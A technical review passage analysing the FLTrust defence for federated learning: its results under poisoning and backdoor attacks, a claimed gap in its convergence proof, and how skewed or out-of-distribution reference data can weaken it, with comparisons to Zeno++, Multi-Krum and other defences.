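| MNIST-0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
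| MNIST-0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

FLTrust's error under attack was at most 0.04 higher than FedAvg's error without an attack. A fifth attack planted a backdoor and multiplied the malicious updates by the number of clients. With FLTrust, this attack succeeded on at most 3% of the test examples containing the trigger, whereas with FedAvg it succeeded on all of them for MNIST-0.5, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

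On MNIST-0.5, FLTrust withstood the existing attacks even when up to 90% of clients were malicious. The adaptive attack lowered that limit to roughly 40% to 60%, depending on the dataset. Enlarging the reference dataset beyond 100 examples reduced the error only slightly on MNIST-0.5.

### What each part contributes

Cao and colleagues removed or changed one part of FLTrust at a time on MNIST-0.5. These are the error rates:

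| Variant | No attack | Label flipping | Attack on Krum | Attack on trimmed mean | Backdoor | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Server trains alone on its 100 examples | 0.21 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reference update joins the average with a score of 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Negative cosines kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
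| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

A model trained on the reference dataset alone had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for FLTrust. FLTrust therefore learns from the clients' data as well as the server's, and the clients contribute most of the improvement beyond 79% accuracy.

Setting negative cosines to zero matters most because it stops them from shrinking the denominator, which is the sum of the clients' scores. In the worked example, multiplying C's rescaled update (−4, −3) by its cosine of −0.96 gives (3.84, 2.88), which points the right way. But keeping C's negative score reduces the sum from 2.36 to 1.40, and the global update becomes twice as long as the reference update. With two clients like C, the sum is 0.44 and the global update is almost nine times as long. With three, the sum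 is negative and the global update points backwards. Honest clients with unusual data can also have negative cosines, which would explain the error of 0.28 without any attack.

Rescaling made little difference except against the backdoor attack, the only attack tested that relies on very long updates. Lengthening short updates as well as shortening long ones improved results by at most 0.01 over shortening alone.

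The 0.94 in the third row is harder to explain. Cao and colleagues suggest that a small reference dataset with the maximum score takes weight away from honest clients. But one extra update among a hundred would matter only if the clients' own scores were very low.

### Independent tests

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 defences, again drawing the server's data from the clients' distribution. FLTrust had the highest average accuracy over attacks in which clients manipulate their updates directly, with 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. DnC, which drops updates that stand out along the direction in which the updates vary most, came second with 83.3% and 69.8%. Plain averaging reached 62.4% and 57.2%. FLTrust's lead was largest when the clients' data differed. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to a server model trained on the same distribution as the clients'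 models.

Their results are less favourable in two respects. On CIFAR-10, DnC beat FLTrust when clients took several training steps per round; the original experiments used only one. On MNIST, attacks through poisoned training data, mostly backdoors, succeeded 18.8% of the time against FLTrust, which was the lowest rate of any defence but far above the original 3%.

Perifanis and Pavlidis report the trust scores that FLTrust gave to honest and malicious clients. Ten clients with differing data fine-tuned the last layer of a network that recognises sketches, and the server had 1,000 reference images. Without an attack, FLTrust was as accurate as FedAvg, at about 97.6%. Honest clients' scores averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 65 to 68 degrees from the reference update. Malicious clients' scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.29.

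In every round, all ten clients had a positive score, so FLTrust reduced the attackers' influence but never excluded them. With three malicious clients, the attackers' share of the total weight fell from 34.3% under FedAvg to 18.2% under FLTrust, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 21.9% to 1.8%. When every client was malicious, FLTrust gave almost no protection, and the backdoor succeeded half the time.

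Each result comes from a single run. Perifanis and Pavlidis acknowledge that taking the reference images from the same source as the test images favours the defence. The server's data did not perfectly match the clients' data, because the clients held sketches that were difficult for the model and the server held a random sample. But the test images resembled the server's data, so the reported accuracy could hardly show any harm from this mismatch.

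### The theorem and its error floor

Cao and colleagues also give a theorem, for training with one step per round. It has three assumptions.

- Assumption 1: the expected loss $F$ is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point $w^*$. The constant $\mu$ is a lower bound on its curvature, and $L$ limits how fast its gradient can change.
- Assumption 2: extreme gradients on individual examples are rare. The constant $\sigma_1$ measures their spread at $w^*$.
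- Assumption 3: every client's dataset and the reference dataset are independent samples from one distribution.

Assumption 3 is the important one here because it rules out both mismatch and non-IID clients. None of the six experiments satisfies all three assumptions. In MNIST-0.1, the clients have identical distributions, but the neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped. HAR uses logistic regression, which is convex, but each client is a different person, so the clients' distributions differ.

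The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for any number of malicious clients, the distance to the best model after $t$ rounds is at most

$$\|w^t-w^*\|\le(1-\rho)^t\,\|w^0-w^*\|+\frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

where

$$\Delta_1=\sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2\,\big(\ln(3/\delta)+d\ln 6\big)}{|D_0|}},\qquad 1-\rho=2\alpha L+24\alpha\Delta_2+\sqrt{1-\tfrac{\mu^2}{4L^2}}$$

Here $|D_0|$ is the number of reference examples, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $\Delta_2$ is a quantity similar to $\Delta_1$ that also shrinks as $|D_0|$ grows.

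If $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, the first term of the bound shrinks toward zero as training continues. The second term remains as an error floor because the server compares every update with a gradient estimated from a limited number of examples. The average of $|D_0|$ independent gradients has a random error proportional to $1/\sqrt{|D_0|}$, so four times as many reference examples halve $\Delta_1$. The guarantee is still loose for neural networks. With 100,000 parameters and 100 reference examples, $\Delta_1$ is about $60\sigma_1$.

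The proof obtains the floor in two steps. In what follows, $g$ and $g_0$ are gradients, so they have the opposite sign to updates. Lemma 1 limits how far the global gradient can be from the true one:

$$\|g-\nabla F\|\le 3\,\|g_0-\nabla F\|+2\,\|\nabla F\|$$

To see why, go from $g$ to $\nabla F$ by way of $g_0$. Neither $g$ nor $g_0$ is longer than $\|g_0\|$, so they are at most $2\|g_0\|$ apart, and $\|g_0\|$ is itself at most $\|g_0-\nabla F\|+\|\nabla F\|$. Lemma 4 then uses Assumption 3 to show that the reference gradient is probably accurate:

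$$\|g_0-\nabla F(w)\|\le 8\Delta_2\,\|w-w^*\|+4\Delta_1$$

### A gap in the convergence argument

The theorem's claim about the long run requires $|1-\rho|<1$, and this condition never holds. The proof sets the learning rate to $\alpha=\mu/(2L^2)$, so that $2\alpha L=\mu/L$ and

$$1-\rho\ \ge\ \sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}}+\frac{\mu}{L}\ >\ 1$$

The square root is less than 1 by at most $\mu^2/(4L^2)$. Since $\mu\le L$, the second term is larger than this gap, so the sum exceeds 1. With $\mu=L$, for example, it is 1.87. The bound on the distance then grows every round, and the supposed floor $12\alpha\Delta_1/\rho$ is negative. Other learning rates lead to the same problem.

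The cause is the term $2\|\nabla F\|$ in Lemma 1. It allows an error twice as long as the true gradient even if the reference gradient is perfect. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) studies gradient descent with a systematic error $b$ that satisfies $\|b\|^2\le m\|\nabla F\|^2+\zeta^2$, and proves convergence, up to an error floor, for $m<1$. The term in Lemma 1 corresponds to $m=4$. Because $g$ lies within 90 degrees of $g_0$, the factor 2 can be reduced to $\sqrt2$, but this gives $m=2$, which is still too large.

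No proof can guarantee that FLTrust converges however many clients are malicious, because there is a counterexample. Suppose the loss is $F(w)=\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, which has its minimum at zero, and the reference update is correct, $-w$. If every client is malicious and sends the same update at just under 90 degrees to $-w$, the trust scores are tiny, but FLTrust divides by their sum, so the malicious updates determine the whole step. The model moves a distance of $\alpha\|w\|$ almost perpendicular to the direction of the minimum, and its distance from the minimum grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the distance grows by about 0.5% per round, or about 145-fold after 1,000 rounds.

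This is consistent with the good experimental results, because honest clients with scores around 0.4 would easily outweigh such attackers. A guarantee for a limited share of malicious clients may well be possible, but the case for FLTrust with matched data currently rests on experiments. The useful parts of the proof are Lemma 1, which is correct but loose, and the estimate of the reference gradient's accuracy.

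### Without the assumption of one distribution

Lemma 1 relies only on the geometry of the averaging rule, so it holds for any reference dataset. We can therefore use it to examine what happens without Assumption 3. Cao and colleagues do not do this, and what follows is an inference from their lemma.

Let $F_0$ be the expected loss on the distribution that the reference dataset comes from. If the honest clients' pooled data have a different distribution, the error of the reference gradient has two parts, as in the Zeno++ bound:

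$$g_0-\nabla F=\underbrace{(g_0-\nabla F_0)}_{\text{sampling noise}}+\underbrace{(\nabla F_0-\nabla F)}_{\text{bias}}$$

For a given model, and with $n$ independent reference examples, the noise averages out to zero, so the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_0-\nabla F\|^2=\frac{V}{n}+\|\nabla F_0-\nabla F\|^2$$

where $V$ is the variance of the gradient on a single reference example. More reference data reduce only the first term.

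The earlier toy model with the digits one, two and three shows the sizes involved at the start of training. If the server's data contain all three digits in equal numbers, as the clients' pooled data do, $V$ is 2/3 and there is no bias. If the server has only ones and twos, $V$ is 1/2 and the bias is (−1/6, −1/6, 1/3), which has length 0.408. The typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is then:

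| Reference examples | All three digits | No threes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.414 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.408 |

A hundred times as much data makes the matched server's gradient ten times as accurate. For the server without threes it changes almost nothing.

The work of Ajalloeian and Stich shows what a bias like this does to ordinary gradient descent, and it applies directly to a server that trains on its reference data alone. If the squared length of the bias is at most $\zeta^2$ and the variance of the noise is at most $\sigma^2$, then with a small enough step size $\gamma$, the squared gradient of $F$, averaged over $T$ steps, is at most

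$$\frac{2\,(F(w_0)-F(w^*))}{T\gamma}+\gamma L\sigma^2+\zeta^2$$

More steps reduce the first term and smaller steps reduce the second, but neither affects the third. (A server that reuses the same examples repeats their sampling error, which then counts towards $\zeta^2$, but a larger dataset reduces this part.) *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) gives a more general bound, which also has a constant term that does not depend on the number or size of the steps.

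Bias can even prevent training from converging. Ajalloeian and Stich give a one-parameter example in which the slope of the loss stays between −1 and 1 and the bias is −2. The biased gradient is then always negative, so the parameter keeps moving in one direction at any step size.

### A large bias does not always cause harm

These inequalities are upper bounds, so they allow a large error but don't show that one occurs. FLTrust can do much better than Lemma 1 suggests because it uses the reference update only to weight and rescale the clients' updates. Suppose that all honest clients send (1, 0), which is also the right update, and that the reference update is (1, 1). The bias is as long as the right update, and Lemma 1 allows an error of up to 5. But every honest client has the same trust score, 0.71, so the weights cancel out and the global update is (1.41, 0), which has the right direction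 but is 41% too long.

Adding a malicious client changes the result. In the next table, one honest client sends (1, 0) and one malicious client sends (0, 1).

| Reference update | Honest client's score | Malicious client's score | Global update without the attacker | Global update with the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), no bias | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | (1.41, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
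| (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0.95 | (3.16, 0) | (0.79, 2.37) |
| (−1, 3) | 0 | 0.95 | none | (0, 3.16) |

With a reference update of (1, 1), the attacker has as much weight as the honest client. With (1, 3) it has three times as much, and with (−1, 3) the attacker alone determines the update. In the first three rows, the model still moves in the right direction without the attacker, so a test without malicious clients could miss how much the mismatch has weakened the defence. Cao and colleagues ran separate tests with skewed reference data, and the error ranged from almost unchanged to that of random guessing.

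When clients' data differ, the reference update can favour some clients over others even without an attacker. If one honest client sends (1, 0) and another sends (0, 1), a reference update of (1, 1) weights them equally, but a reference update of (1, 3) gives the second client three times the weight of the first. The global update is then (0.79, 2.37), the same as in the third row of the table, and the model learns mainly from the clients whose data resemble the server's.

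## FLTrust with a skewed reference dataset: from small losses to chance level

Cao and colleagues also tested FLTrust with reference datasets that had the wrong class shares. They kept the size at 100 examples but drew a growing fraction from class 1, which in MNIST is the digit one, and the rest at random from the other classes. The bias probability is the fraction drawn from class 1. The value that means no mismatch is 0.1 for datasets with ten classes, 0.17 for HAR, which has six, and 0.125 for CH-MNIST, which has eight. The labels stayed correct and the examples still came from the clients' own data, so only the class shares changed.

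These are the error rates without an attack and under the adaptive attack on FLTrust, with 20% of the clients malicious:

| Dataset | Attack | No bias | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-0.1 | none | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| | adaptive | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MNIST-0.5 | none | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
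| | adaptive | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | none | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| | adaptive | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | adaptive | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| HAR | none | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| | adaptive | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
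| CH-MNIST | none | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| | adaptive | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Bias probabilities up to 0.4 raise the error only slightly, by at most 0.02 without an attack and at most 0.07 under the adaptive attack. At 0.4, class 1 already has four times its proper share of the reference data on the ten-class datasets.

Beyond that point the error tends to jump. Without an attack, the error on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.21 at a bias of 0.6 to 0.90, which is chance level, at a bias of 0.8. On MNIST-0.5 it rises from 0.11 at a bias of 0.8 to 0.80 at a bias of 1.0. An attack makes the jump happen at a lower bias. Under the adaptive attack, the error on MNIST-0.5 rises from 0.13 at a bias of 0.6 to 0.90 at 0.8, while the errors on Fashion-MNIST and CH-MNIST are already at chance level at 0.6. HAR is the exception, with an error that never exceeds 0.48.

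### When the defence does more harm than the attack

Other attacks sometimes do more damage than the adaptive attack. On MNIST-0.1 with a bias of 0.6, FLTrust has an error of 0.12 under the adaptive attack but 0.89 under the attack designed for Krum. Plain averaging, which has no defence, has an error of 0.10 under the Krum attack. At a bias of 0.8, label flipping gives FLTrust an error of 0.78, compared with 0.06 for plain averaging. Plain averaging is still unsafe because other attacks ruin it, but a badly skewed reference dataset can make FLTrust vulnerable to attacks that do little damage to plain averaging.

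At a bias of 0.6, the MNIST-0.1 model fails under the Krum attack but has an error of 0.05 when all clients are honest. A test without attackers would therefore give little warning of the failure.

The adaptive attack's weaker result also suggests that the danger is greater than the table shows. The adaptive attack starts its search from the updates produced by the trimmed-mean attack. On MNIST-0.1, these two attacks produce identical error rates up to a bias of 0.6, so the search apparently found nothing better than its starting point. The Krum attack's result at 0.6 shows that far more harmful updates existed.

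Perhaps surprisingly, the Krum attack succeeds on MNIST-0.1, where the clients' data are alike, but produces an error of only 0.12 on MNIST-0.5 at the same bias. A plausible reason is that a reference dataset full of ones pushes the model to answer "one" too often. When all honest clients have the same mix of digits, their updates all counter this bias, so they all get low trust scores, while an attacker's update that is the opposite of an honest one resembles the server's. In MNIST-0.5, one group of clients has a surplus of ones, so their updates resemble the reference update and some honest clients keep some weight.

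Without an attack, the order is reversed, with an error of 0.34 on MNIST-0.1 and 0.80 on MNIST-0.5 at a bias of 1.0. Clients with similar data get similar scores and so roughly equal weights, but when their data differ, most of the weight goes to clients with many images of the digit 1.

### How the model gets stuck on one answer

Cao and colleagues report the jumps without explaining them. FLTrust's formula may explain them, at least for a bias of 1.0, but nobody has tested this inference directly.

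Suppose all 100 reference images are ones. The gradient at the model's outputs is again the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the toy model with three digits gives "one" the probability $p$ and splits the rest equally, the length of the reference update is

$$\|g_0\|=\sqrt{\tfrac32}\,(1-p)$$

The difference between prediction and answer has length 0.816 at the start, when $p=1/3$. The length falls to 0.122 when $p=0.9$ and to 0.012 when $p=0.99$. In a neural network, the gradient of every parameter is a multiple of this difference, so the whole reference update normally shrinks too.

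Training then goes as follows.

1. Because the global update lies within 90 degrees of $g_0$, a small enough step lowers the loss on the reference images.
2. The easiest way to lower the loss on a set of ones is to answer "one" more often, whatever the image.
3. Once the model answers "one" too often, honest clients with other digits send updates that would correct it. These updates conflict with $g_0$, so many of them get a trust score of zero.
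4. FLTrust rescales the remaining updates to the length of $g_0$, which is now close to zero. The model hardly moves any more and keeps answering "one".

With balanced reference data, $g_0$ also shrinks as the model improves, but a small $g_0$ then means that the model recognises all the digits in the reference dataset. If the dataset contains only ones, $g_0$ can be small even when the model misclassifies every other digit.

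The MNIST results support this account. At a bias of 1.0, the error is 0.89 under the attacks on Krum and on the trimmed mean, in both versions of MNIST. A model that always answers "one" would have the same error after rounding, because it would be right on 11.35% of the test images. Always answering any other digit would give an error of at least 0.90, since the next most common digit, two, makes up only 10.32% of the test images.

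The adaptive attack gives an error of 0.90 instead, so those models must have failed in some other way, perhaps by always giving a different answer. The CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST errors cannot be used to tell how the models failed, because all classes are equally common in those test sets and any constant answer gives 0.90. No error in the experiment is higher than 0.90, so the skewed class shares reduced accuracy to chance level but not clearly below it.

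The two error rates that don't fit are 0.34 on MNIST-0.1 and 0.48 on HAR. A constant answer to six roughly equally common activities would be wrong about 83% of the time, so the HAR model still distinguishes several activities. The likely reason is that a model can fit a set of ones in two ways: it can label everything "one", or it can learn to recognise ones. The second way requires useful features, which the model learns from honest clients' updates along with the other digits. Once training reaches either solution, $g_0$ shrinks and the model changes little. HAR also uses logistic regression on 561 ready-made features, so the model has fewer features to learn. But this doesn't explain why HAR's error is 0.48 both without an attack and under every attack.

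The explanation has to change at a bias of 0.8, because the other 20 reference images still produce a gradient when the model always answers "one". Training can still nearly stop if the model ignores the image and its probabilities match the class shares in the reference dataset, with 0.8 for "one" and about 0.02 for each other class. Raising or lowering any of these probabilities for all images would then increase the reference loss. Only learning to tell the images apart would reduce it, and that is slow at first if the images are hard to distinguish. This may be why CIFAR-10, the hardest of the six tasks, is the only one to collapse at 0.8 without an attack.

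Random sampling also matters at this level of bias. Twenty images for nine classes is about two per class. If the server draws them independently, the probability that at least one class is missing is 64%, compared with 8% at a bias of 0.6. But a single missing class out of ten would lower accuracy by at most about ten percentage points, so this can't explain a fall to chance level by itself.

### What happens to the backdoor defence

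FLTrust's protection against backdoors holds up better. At a bias of 0.8, the backdoor succeeds on at most 5% of test inputs with the trigger on all six datasets. This is probably because FLTrust shortens the attack's very long updates regardless of the reference update's direction.

Some of the low rates are misleading, though. With CIFAR-10 at a bias of 0.8, the success rate is 0.00 but the model's error is 0.90. The attacker's target was "bird", and a model that always predicts some other class gives a success rate of zero, however inaccurate it is. On HAR at a bias of 1.0, the success rate is 0.34, the highest in the experiment. The attacker's target was "walking upstairs", which is class 1 if the numbering starts from zero. If so, the skewed reference dataset was already pushing the model towards the attacker's target.

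### A gradual decline with 100 classes

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) repeated the test on a very different dataset, Purchase-100, which contains shopping records in 100 classes, each record with 600 yes-or-no features. There were 100 clients with similar data, 20 of them malicious, and the server had 100 reference examples. In the paper's new attack, also called XFED, malicious clients don't communicate with each other. Each computes an honest update and shifts it backwards by a distance estimated from how much the global model has recently moved between rounds.

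The paper reports the accuracy without an attack and the attack impact, which is how many percentage points of accuracy the attack removes. Subtracting the impact from the accuracy without an attack gives the accuracy under attack. The second column follows from the definition of bias probability. For example, at a bias probability of 0.1, ten examples come from one class, and the other 90 can cover at most 90 of the remaining 99 classes.

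| Bias probability | Classes missing, at least | Accuracy, no attack | Attack impact | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 73.91% | 8.83 | 65.08% |
| 0.3 | 29 | 71.52% | 9.95 | 61.57% |
| 0.5 | 49 | 68.50% | 10.25 | 58.25% |
| 0.7 | 69 | 61.90% | 14.82 | 47.08% |
| 0.9 | 89 | 60.22% | 17.11 | 43.11% |

Accuracy falls steadily but stays far above the chance level of 1%. At a bias of 0.9, the reference dataset covers at most 11 of the 100 classes, yet the model gets 60% of the test examples right, so it must have learned most of the classes from the clients.

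Mouri and colleagues describe a bias of 0.1 as giving every class an equal share, but that is true only with ten classes. With 100 classes, an equal share would be 0.01, so the chosen class already has ten times that in the first row. The experiment therefore has no matched case for comparison, and the skew may do more harm than the table shows.

There are several likely reasons for the gradual decline:

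- The test stops at 0.9. In the FLTrust experiment without an attack, five of the six datasets also got only slightly worse up to 0.8 and then failed at 1.0.
- The clients have similar data, so the weights roughly cancel out, as on MNIST-0.1.
- The attackers do not know which defence the server uses and do not adapt to it.

The paper doesn't test any of these explanations. A run at 1.0, or one with non-IID clients, would help to separate them.

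Even with the most skewed reference data, FLTrust does better on this dataset than plain averaging, which keeps only 7.3% accuracy under the same attack, and the median, which keeps 35.8%. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best, keeps 57.1%. FLTrust is clearly more accurate than Multi-Krum at a bias of 0.1, about level at 0.5 and ten points worse at 0.7. A server with heavily skewed reference data would therefore do better here to ignore it and use Multi-Krum.

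This fits the advice of Mouri and colleagues, who recommend FLTrust if the server can collect a small trusted dataset, and Multi-Krum if it can't and fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. They also object that a reference dataset breaks the rule that the server must not store client data. That objection doesn't apply to data from other sources, but such data are more likely to have class proportions that don't match the clients'.

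### Skewed data in other schemes

Skewed reference data also weakens another defence that relies on a server-held dataset, which *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tests against label flipping by 60% of the clients. With 1,500 images that match the clients' data, accuracy reaches 91.3% within 100 rounds. When the server's images cover only five of the ten classes, accuracy still peaks at 82.8%, but training becomes unstable and ends at 63.6%, so reporting only the best round would miss most of the damage. Turning the server's images grey has a much smaller effect, adding 6 rounds to the time needed to reach 60% accuracy and 13 to reach 80%.

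*martFL* (2023) compares defences for a marketplace in which a buyer pays data owners for model updates. It concludes that FLTrust "heavily depends on the root dataset". FLTrust performs as well as a rival scheme, CFFL, when the buyer's dataset is unbiased, but slightly worse when it is biased.

### Honest clients can still look suspicious

Even with a perfectly representative reference dataset, an honest client with unusual data may get a low trust score.

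Let $u$ be the average of the honest updates, and suppose the reference update points in exactly that direction. Client $i$ sends $u+d_i$, where $d_i$ is the part that is specific to its own data. If $d_i$ is at a right angle to $u$, the client's trust score is

$$\frac{\|u\|}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2+\|d_i\|^2}}$$

A score of 0.4 means that the client-specific part is 2.3 times as long as the common part. If $d_i$ points partly against $u$, the score is lower and can be zero.

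For example, suppose the toy model gives "one" a probability of 0.4 and "two" and "three" 0.3 each. There are three honest clients: one holds only ones, another only twos and the third only threes. The reference dataset contains all three digits equally, so the server's update slightly lowers the probability of "one".

| | Update | Cosine | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, all digits | (−0.07, 0.03, 0.03) | – | – |
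| Client with ones | (0.6, −0.3, −0.3) | −1 | 0 |
| Client with twos | (−0.4, 0.7, −0.3) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Client with threes | (−0.4, −0.3, 0.7) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

FLTrust gives the client with the ones no weight, although the client is honest and the reference data are perfect. In this symmetrical case, the other two clients' updates still average to the right direction. In a real network, excluding a client can also prevent the model from learning patterns found only in that client's data.

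The problem tends to get worse late in training. As the model approaches the best solution for the pooled data, $u$ shrinks towards zero, but each client's own part doesn't, because a different model still fits that client's data better. Sampling noise also matters more at this stage. In the example, the server's update has a length of 0.082, which is no more than the typical error calculated earlier for 100 matched reference examples.

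It is harder to say how often this happens in practice, because most experiments with FLTrust report only accuracy. The most direct measure is the false positive rate, which *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) defines as the share of honest clients that a defence wrongly labels malicious.

Perifanis and Pavlidis do report trust scores, and FLTrust never excluded a client in their experiments, even though some clients lacked up to three of the ten kinds of sketch and a single kind made up 39% of one client's data. This is reassuring, but the conditions were favourable because the model was already 97.66% accurate before federated training began.

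The gap between honest and malicious clients was also small in one test, where the malicious half relabelled circles as donuts. The malicious clients' average score was 0.29, and the honest clients' was 0.43. The malicious clients held only 21% of all the circles, so most of their data was correctly labelled and their updates were mostly useful.

*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) tests a related filter on clients whose class shares are drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard method in which a smaller parameter $\alpha$ makes the shares more uneven. When $\alpha$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the filter rejects more honest clients, even though it compares each client with the others in the same round. The paper's figures don't show which clients are rejected, so it is unclear whether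 those with the rarest data are rejected most often.

### Does a reference dataset for each group help?

*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) tries to solve the problem by dividing the clients into groups with similar data. Each group runs FLTrust separately with its own reference dataset, and the server then averages the groups' results. The CIFAR-10 test used ten groups of ten clients, and half of each group's images came from one class. Each group's reference dataset had the same skew as its clients' data, while ordinary FLTrust used one reference dataset for all clients.

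| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | FLTrust | One reference dataset per group |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Label flipping | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Attack on Krum | 32.1% | 48.4% |
| Attack on trimmed mean | 32.6% | 51.7% |

Without an attack, the two versions perform almost equally well, so any misjudgement of honest clients does little harm. Under the two attacks that manipulate the direction of updates, using separate datasets adds 16 and 19 points. Such gains would be expected if ordinary FLTrust gives honest clients low scores, because attackers then need less trust to gain influence.

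But the comparison favours the group version, which had 100 reference examples for each of the ten groups and so used ten times as much trusted data as ordinary FLTrust. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 examples among the groups on MNIST, the group version's accuracy without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%, well below ordinary FLTrust's 95.2%. They also couldn't reproduce the 82% accuracy that Cao and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, and suspect an undisclosed starting model or preprocessing step. Their results are therefore better evidence of how the two versions differ than of how accurate FLTrust can be.

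In a test with wildlife photographs, the three groups were cameras in a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland. Under the attack on the trimmed mean, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0%, while the group version's fell only from 64.6% to 60.3%. Plain averaging was more accurate than both, with and without attacks. Rassou and Gonzalez point out that photographs from one landscape differ in weather, light and camera position, so even a local reference dataset may represent its clients poorly. They trained for only 200 rounds, which may also have favoured plain averaging.

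### More reference data, or longer steps?

Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (*KeTS*, 2025) compared FLTrust with their own defence, which checks whether each client's updates are consistent over time and needs no reference data. They gave the server equal numbers of each class and the clients uneven shares of the classes, with $\alpha=0.5$. On MNIST, FLTrust needed more than 2,000 reference images to match their method, over three times as many as an average client had. They attribute this to the difference between the reference dataset and the clients' individual datasets.

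That explanation is doubtful. Adding more balanced images makes the reference update less noisy, but it doesn't make the reference dataset more like a client whose images are mostly sevens. If differences between clients were the main cause, FLTrust's accuracy should also have dropped as those differences grew, but it stayed roughly constant.

The number of training steps may explain part of the result. Clients went through their data five times per round in batches of 200, so a client with 600 images took 15 steps. If the server did the same, it would take 5 steps with 100 images and 50 with 2,000. More steps usually make the reference update longer, and FLTrust rescales every client's update to that length. Training lasted only 50 rounds, and plain averaging without an attack reached only 83.8% accuracy, so longer updates could well have improved accuracy. Giving the server the same number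 of steps as the clients, as the original algorithm specifies, would rule out this explanation.

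## Out-of-distribution reference data: how accuracy can fall below chance

Skewed class shares reduced FLTrust to chance level but not clearly below it. To fall below chance, a model has to learn wrong answers from malicious clients or bad labels. Reference data from a different source can help malicious clients by making the server score their updates higher than the honest ones.

The original experiments on FLTrust and Zeno++ did not test out-of-distribution reference data. For FLTrust, Cao and colleagues changed only the proportion of each class in the reference data. For Zeno++, Xie and colleagues formally require the server's dataset to differ from every client's and suggest that a trusted third party could supply it, but their experiments used reference data that matched the clients' data.

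Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private and Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning*, tested a server that used images of Japanese characters to judge clients that held images of digits, clothes or tissue samples. When 40% of the clients flipped their labels, accuracy on MNIST fell to 1%. A small example shows how a defence can make a model worse than guessing.

### How a defence can reverse training

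Nine honest clients send the update (1, 0), which is the right direction, and one attacker sends (−1, 0). The reference update is (−0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and is 127 degrees from the honest updates.

| Server's rule | Global update with the attacker | Global update without the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | (0.8, 0) | (1, 0) |
| FLTrust | (−1, 0) | undefined |
| FLTrust with the reference update as a fallback | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

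With FedAvg, the attacker slows the model by a fifth, but the model still moves in the right direction. In FLTrust, the honest updates have a cosine of −0.6 with the reference update, so their trust scores are zero. The attacker's score is 0.6. Because FLTrust divides by the sum of the scores, which is also 0.6, the attacker gets all the weight, and the model moves at full speed in the wrong direction. The attacker can do this without knowing anything about the defence, by reversing the sign of an honest update.

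Without the attacker, all scores are zero. In most numerical software this produces an invalid number, which would spread to every parameter unless the code handles this case. The fallback that Perifanis and Pavlidis use would move the first parameter by −0.6, in the wrong direction, even though every client is honest.

Zeno++ would also accept the attacker's gradient and reject the other nine. Without the attacker, no gradient would pass its test, so it would wait indefinitely.

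The original Zeno is less fragile in this example if it drops few gradients. The honest gradients tie for the lowest score, so with $b=1$ the server drops one of them and averages the other eight with the attacker's, which moves the model by 7/9, or about 0.78, in the right direction. With $b=9$ it keeps only the attacker's gradient. Setting $b$ high to guard against many suspected clients therefore does more harm than setting it low when the reference update is reversed, although with matched data the greater danger is setting it too low.

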